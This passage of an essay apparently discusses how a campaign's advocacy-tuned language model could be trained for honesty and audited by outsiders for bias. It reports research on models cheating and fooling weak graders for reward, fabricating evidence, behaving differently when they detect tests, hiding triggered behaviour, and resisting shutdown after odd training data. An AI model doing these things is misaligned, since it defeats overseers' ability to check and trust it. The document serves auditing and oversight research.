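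Rewarding honesty too much causes a different error. When the honest answer "buggy" earned about three times as much reward on average as the unchecked answer, two models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. A bonus for concessions could likewise teach the campaign's model to concede to bad objections. Justified refutations and justified concessions should earn the same reward. The model should also be able to admit ignorance without being scored as if it had answered falsely. *TruthRL* (2025) does this by scoring "I don't know" above a false answer.

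A model could still satisfy the omission check by mentioning the university study in the last line of a long reply. The model also learns very little about persuasion from the conditional reward until some of its replies pass, which is a good reason to begin with the sorted objections and their example replies.

### Add a separate honest report

After each reply, the campaign could have the model write a second answer that the resident's opinion doesn't affect. In it, the model would give its own probability for the main claim and name the best point on the other side. The campaign would reward this second answer only for honesty and make it available to residents and the official.

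OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar method. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking received a further request to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it had followed each, and note any uncertainties. A separate grader scored this "confession", and the score never affected the reward for the main answer. The model could therefore cheat on a task, keep the reward for cheating, and earn more by admitting it.

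In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

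In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this might happen. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. A false confession might also fool the grader half the time. But a model that has cheated can usually show how, and if the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession gets more reward on average than a false one.

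The argument applies better to some parts of the campaign's report than to others. A grader can easily verify the admission "I left out the university study" by reading the reply, but not that 0.69 is the right probability for the clean-air claim. A proper scoring rule would help only with claims whose truth is already known.

Motivated reasoning is also harder to confess than cheating. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, not deceit, and an advocate that has come to accept its own slanted case would see nothing to confess. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors got worse at recognising their own fabrications during training. Extra training in spotting fabrications made them almost perfect at it but barely reduced their misconduct. Such training might still help a model confess its lies.

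The report also needs its own reward. Feng and colleagues taught a small model to admit when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it further, rewarding only correct solutions. Across 20 runs, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. A campaign that taught its model to be candid and then rewarded only persuasion would leave the model's candour largely to chance.

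The questions should be about a particular reply. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave in situations described to them with how they actually behaved. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated harmful behaviour. Asking the campaign's model whether it is biased would therefore reveal little. Specific questions can still miss things, because a model may answer honestly without mentioning what people didn't think to ask, as Barak and colleagues note. A capable model might also learn to present a weak objection as the strongest, so the grader should compare its choice with the outsiders' list.

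Training the report could change the model's main answers too, since both use the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

### Is an advocate who concedes a worse advocate?

The campaign could reasonably object that it is paying for an advocate, and that its opponents won't volunteer the weaknesses in their own case. Training for honesty did make Wei and colleagues' prosecutors less persuasive than training for persuasion alone. With the persuasion reward alone, the average shift in the juror's belief rose by 76% in one model and more than doubled in another. With the penalty, the prosecutors were still more persuasive than the untrained models, but the shift rose by only 26% to 27%, or by 31% to 49% after training on GPT-5.4-mini's examples.

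In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis of experiments on how people respond to one-sided and two-sided messages. Messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raised them without refuting them were slightly less persuasive. This suggests that the first record in the training set should make the campaign more persuasive, and the concession to the null study should make it slightly less persuasive.

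During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues gave American soldiers one-sided or two-sided arguments that the war with Japan would be long. The two-sided version worked better on soldiers who had disagreed at first, and the one-sided version worked better on those who already agreed. Most people who bring objections to the campaign's model also start out disagreeing. In a later experiment, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis found that people who had heard both sides were less likely to change their minds when they then heard a counterargument.

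The university study is public, so residents may well come across the counterargument. In the table of rewards, leaving the study out gained 4 points of support and reporting it gained 1. Suppose that residents who later learn of the omission end up 10 points less favourable than before the conversation, like those who caught the invented asthma figure. Then hiding the study gains less support than reporting it if more than about one resident in five finds out. If fewer do, hiding it gains more, and the campaign has little reason to choose an honest model unless someone outside can check.

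## How could an outsider check such a model?

An outside tester needs to ask the campaign's model the same questions before and after tuning to find out what the tuning changed. The campaign would have to keep the earlier copy and give the tester access to both. The tester should be someone both sides accept, which rules out the university group, since its study is in dispute.

The tester should also write the questions and keep them secret. In 2026, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which aren't public, it performed like a model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek may have reported only the tests that suited it, and a campaign could do the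 same.

### Six tests

The tester could run six tests on both copies. Each measures one of the four things that tuning might change.

| Test | What it measures | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Matched studies with opposite results | Response to new evidence | Tuning makes the model discount or criticise the unwelcome study more, but not the welcome one |
| Balanced evidence on many questions | Response to new evidence | Estimates rise, on average, in the campaign's favour |
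| Neutral questions about the charge and other topics | Answers out of role | Answers shift toward the campaign without good reason, or shift on unrelated topics |
| Forecasts that events will settle | Stated confidence | The Brier score gets worse, or claims that help the campaign come true less often than the model predicts |
| Audit of citations and omissions | Arguments in role | Sources don't exist or don't support the claim, or unfavourable facts go missing more often than favourable ones |
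| Statement of the critics' case | Arguments in role | Critics can tell it from a statement by a real critic |

The matched-studies test uses two versions of a study with the same methods, such as the six-monitor study and its twin. Suppose the tuned copy starts at 90%, falls to 89% after the null result and rises to 93.5% after the favourable one. Both changes look small, as they should for a model that starts out so sure. But the favourable study multiplied the model's odds by about 1.6, which is right for a reader with reasonable doubts about the monitors. The null result multiplied them by 0.9, when the same doubts should have led to a factor of 0.57 and an estimate of about 84%. If the untuned copy discounts both studies equally, the tuned copy fails the test.

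The tester should also count how often each copy criticizes a study. Suppose the tuned copy objects to the six monitors in 80 of 100 conversations about the null result and 30 of 100 about its twin, while the untuned copy objects in 55 and 50. A small gap can be reasonable in a model that already rates the charge highly, but the tuned copy's 50-point gap is much harder to justify. The tester needs many pairs of studies, because even 1,000 conversations about one pair would show only how the model treats that pair.

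Neutral questions should cover the charge, other transport policies, and subjects such as housing and policing. A shift on the charge can be justified, because the campaign's replies may contain true facts that the untuned copy didn't know. Those facts wouldn't explain a shift on policing. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Asia research institute CEIAS, describes this kind of spillover. Researchers asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries, and the models sometimes recited China's official positions instead. Kimi did this in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

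The model's forecasts should concern matters close to the cause, such as whether buses in a city with a new charge will be faster next spring than they were last spring. If every question is worded so that "yes" helps the campaign, the tester can compare the model's average probability with the share of claims that come true. With 200 independent questions, this comparison can usually detect overconfidence of about 10 percentage points. Questions about one city in one year aren't independent, because a single bus strike could affect the answers to many of them, so the tester should spread the questions across cities.

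To audit citations, the tester looks up a random sample of those in the model's replies to residents. If 300 citations contain no fault, the tester can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05). To check for omissions, the tester needs a list of material facts on both sides, which people with no stake in the charge should write before they see any replies.

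The last test is a version of the Ideological Turing Test, in which someone tries to describe an opponent's views in terms the opponent would accept. Each opponent of the charge reads two statements of the case against it, one by the model and one by a real opponent, and guesses which is which. If they can't tell, they will pick the model's statement as the real one about half the time. About 50 opponents would be enough to detect a fall to 30%. The tester should also ask the opponents whether the model left out their best argument, since they might recognise its statement only by its polished style. A model could pass this test and still give the critics' case no weight, so the test can't replace the matched studies.

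### How many questions are enough?

The test with balanced evidence needs many questions because it is meant to detect a small but consistent bias. For each question, the outsider gives the model a claim that would help the campaign and asks how likely it is to be true, then supplies two equally good studies with opposite results and asks again. If each study had an 80% chance of getting the right answer, the favourable one should multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the unfavourable one by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so the model's final estimate should match its first.

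A biased model might trust the favourable study but assume an even chance that the unfavourable one is worthless, and so equally likely to give either result. The unfavourable study would then multiply its odds by 0.35/0.65 instead of 1/4, and the pair together would raise its estimate from 0.50 to 0.68. A real model would probably be less biased than this and less consistent. Suppose the changes vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 0.05. With the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of items needed is

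n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.05)² = 125.4, or 126 items

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same rule, which puts the smallest detectable change at 2.8 standard errors. With 126 items, the standard error is 0.2/√126 = 0.018, and 2.8 times that is 0.05. Detecting a rise half as large would take four times as many items, or about 500.

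The tester also has to subtract the untuned copy's average change, because that copy may lean too. If the two copies' changes have a correlation of 0.5 across items, their difference also has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 126 items are still enough. If the changes are uncorrelated, the tester needs 252 items.

A tester learns less from a reworded question than from a new one. Kaplan had another model write six versions of most questions, and found that the similarity of the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance tripled, the tester would need about 380 wordings to learn as much as from 126 separate questions.

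The tester should set the rule for passing and failing before seeing any results. A sensible rule would fail the model if the 95% confidence interval for its extra rise lies entirely above zero, and pass it if the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. With about 140 items, a model with no lean has an 80% chance of meeting the condition for passing. If neither condition is met, the test is inconclusive and the tester needs more items. If both are met, the lean is real but small, and the tester should publish its size and let people judge.

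Before comparing the copies, the tester should run the same copy twice to measure the noise, as Kaplan did with 40 combinations of model and settings. On one set of questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Most of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons came from randomness in the tested models, and at most 16% came from the model that graded the answers, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better grader would.

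### Published tests of political bias

Developers and governments already test models for political slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing political positions, for instance about the healthcare policies of Democrats and Republicans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

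| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. But agreement doesn't show that the graders are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the two answers hadn't engaged with the request.

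The models also ran under unequal conditions, because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Organisations that build on Claude don't have to use those instructions, so a campaign couldn't cite Claude's score as evidence about its own tuned version. The test also concentrates on American politics, and it covers only single answers, so it would miss a slant that develops over a long argument.

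OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers from 0 (best) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a valid reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, especially those with liberal wording.

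OpenAI's test counts covering one side more than the other as a fault, which is close to what the audit of omissions measures. The test makes an exception when a user asks for one side. That is reasonable for a general assistant but would excuse much of what the campaign's model tells residents. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so it wouldn't reveal a model that searches only for studies that support its side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics, so such an average is of little use for judging a model that talks only about a disputed policy.

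These companies tested their own models, whereas CAISI published tests of a foreign company's models in September 2025. It reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, on one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so the slant was probably in the weights and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

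CAISI was an outsider to DeepSeek, but it had an interest in the results. The commerce secretary announced them as proof that "American AI dominates". A government can also delay unwelcome results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that officials hesitated and left the results unpublished for months. A campaign's tester should therefore commit to a publication date before testing begins.

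CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages, using a larger set of questions, so the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who asked only in English would have missed most of the slant, so the campaign's model needs testing in every language that residents use with it. CAISI's 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives no results for party narratives, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) doesn't mention them or list a test for them, so the published record doesn't show whether newer Chinese models are more or less slanted.

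These evaluations are useful precedents for checking a model's answers on other topics, and partly for checking what it omits. But none of them measures how far a model's estimate moves when it is given a new study, so a model could score well on all three and still dismiss the university study.

### Looking past the answers

A tester with access to the model's internal activity can look for signs of bias that don't appear in its answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled cases as motivated when a hint had changed the model's answer, then trained probes to recognise them. They used only cases where the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

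A probe applied at the end of the reasoning detected motivated answers better than GPT-5 nano did from reading the whole text. A probe applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano. When the early probe had to distinguish motivated cases from all others, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random motivated case above a random unmotivated one) was between 65% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to choose answers for closer inspection, but not to conclude that any single answer was motivated.

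In one set of tests, a probe identified which option the hint had favoured with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end, possibly because the model came back to the hint as it approached its answer. A tester who probed only the middle might therefore find nothing.

The experiment used three small open models, multiple-choice questions and hints in the prompt. With an advocacy-tuned model, the motive comes from training, so there is no hint to look for. A tester could instead label an answer as motivated when only the tuned copy of the model takes the campaign's side, then train a probe on those labels. Nobody has shown that this works, and some of the changed answers could reflect real knowledge gained in training. GPT-5 nano is also a small model, and a stronger model might have matched the probes.

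Step-by-step reasoning can also hide a change in a model, as Kaplan's experiment shows. Kaplan finetuned small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked unrelated questions, such as whether the model would accept more access than its task required. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B gave acceptable answers about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. But with its reasoning switched off, it gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference.

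One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. The campaign's objections and replies contain no reasoning either, so its model might give the official a fair estimate after thinking for a minute and a slanted one on a cheaper, faster setting. The tester should run every test with and without reasoning and report both results.

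Kaplan compared the harmful training with correct training because any finetuning can change a model. Correct medical advice alone made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests. It also moved Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content then did, although Qwen's behaviour on the related questions got no worse. A tester who finds a change in the campaign's model should check that it doesn't also appear in a copy finetuned on unrelated text, such as customer-service replies. The tester should also report each test separately, because in Kaplan's first run an overall score across seven traits stayed the same while two of the traits clearly changed.

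Models can often tell when they are being tested, and Kaplan warns that a model can defeat any test of its answers by behaving differently on test-like questions. The tester should therefore base the questions on real ones from residents and officials.

Some behaviour appears only after a prompt that the tester hasn't thought of. If the campaign has tied the model's advocacy to an instruction, for example, a different phrase might also set it off. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) look for such behaviour by briefly training the model to show it. They use blatant examples but adjust only 3% to 25% of the trainable weights. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't.

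Kane and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting techniques couldn't distinguish these models from normal ones, but the brief training could. The training also worked on seven models that other researchers had built, including one opposed to AI regulation and one that made up citations, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour.

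For the congestion charge, the examples would show a model dismissing sound studies. If the tuned copy learned this behavior much faster than the untuned one, the tester would have good reason to search for prompts that trigger it. The result wouldn't be conclusive, since Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The tester also has to guess what to look for and needs permission to finetune the model.

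Reading the training data seems easier. The tester could count how many of the campaign's objections end in a concession. If none do, the problem is clear without a probe. Side effects are harder to predict. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small training sets that look ordinary but cause unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575. The paper also cites a real case in which business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and people noticed only after its release.

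Ye and colleagues showed 64 of their training sets to machine learning researchers and asked them to choose, from a list of eight behaviours, one that each set would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many sets caused several behaviours. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sets caused. When only the behaviour each set was designed to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

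Those sets came from a search for surprising effects, so the campaign's data may be easier to judge. Even so, if an expert reads the campaign's replies and finds nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe. An AI reader could suggest which side effects to look for, but the tester would still have to test the model.

### What the sponsor should disclose

The campaign should say, next to every reply, whom the model speaks for. It should also publish the model's standing instructions, the documents it searches, and the objections, replies and any reward rule used in training. It should keep personal details in residents' objections private. With this material, outsiders can see whether the model ever learned to concede and whether its documents include the university study. They also need to know which original model the campaign used and when each version went into service.

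A test result applies only to the version tested. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose answers denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. Other developers had made a model from it whose answers stated that the evidence showed the camps existed. Further training can add or remove a slant, so the campaign should have the model retested whenever it changes the weights, and after any change to the instructions or documents that could affect the answers.

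Disclosure may cost the campaign some influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, with GPT-4.1. The model had instructions to argue for the consensus among economists without making up evidence. Before the conversation, some people read a notice about bias:

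| Notice | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems may be biased in general | About the same | None detectable |
| Training data leans against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus facts suggesting that OpenAI's chief executive supports the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict. The share who completely abandoned their misconception fell from 34% to 22%. The warning made people less willing to accept corrections that were probably sound, since the model was arguing for the expert view.

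A label that names the campaign could plausibly reduce persuasion much as a warning of bias against the reader's party did. The two aren't quite the same, but residents who dislike the charge might well take the label as such a warning. Part of the fall in persuasion would be reasonable, since the campaign selects the evidence. The campaign will be tempted to use a vague notice that AI can be biased, which had no detectable effect in the experiment. A disclosure rule should require it to name the sponsor and the side that the model is trained to defend.

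Governments can also make testing a condition of buying a model. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that the US government would require companies selling it AI to measure political bias. A city could require the same measurement for any model that addresses residents on a public matter, along with the matched studies.

Publishing the results could also help an honest campaign. A resident who knows only whom the model speaks for has to be equally wary of everything it says. If an outside tester reports that the model cites real sources and mentions the university study, the resident has a reason to trust those parts more. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test whether such a report would restore any of the lost persuasiveness, but a campaign could find out by showing the report to a random half of its visitors.
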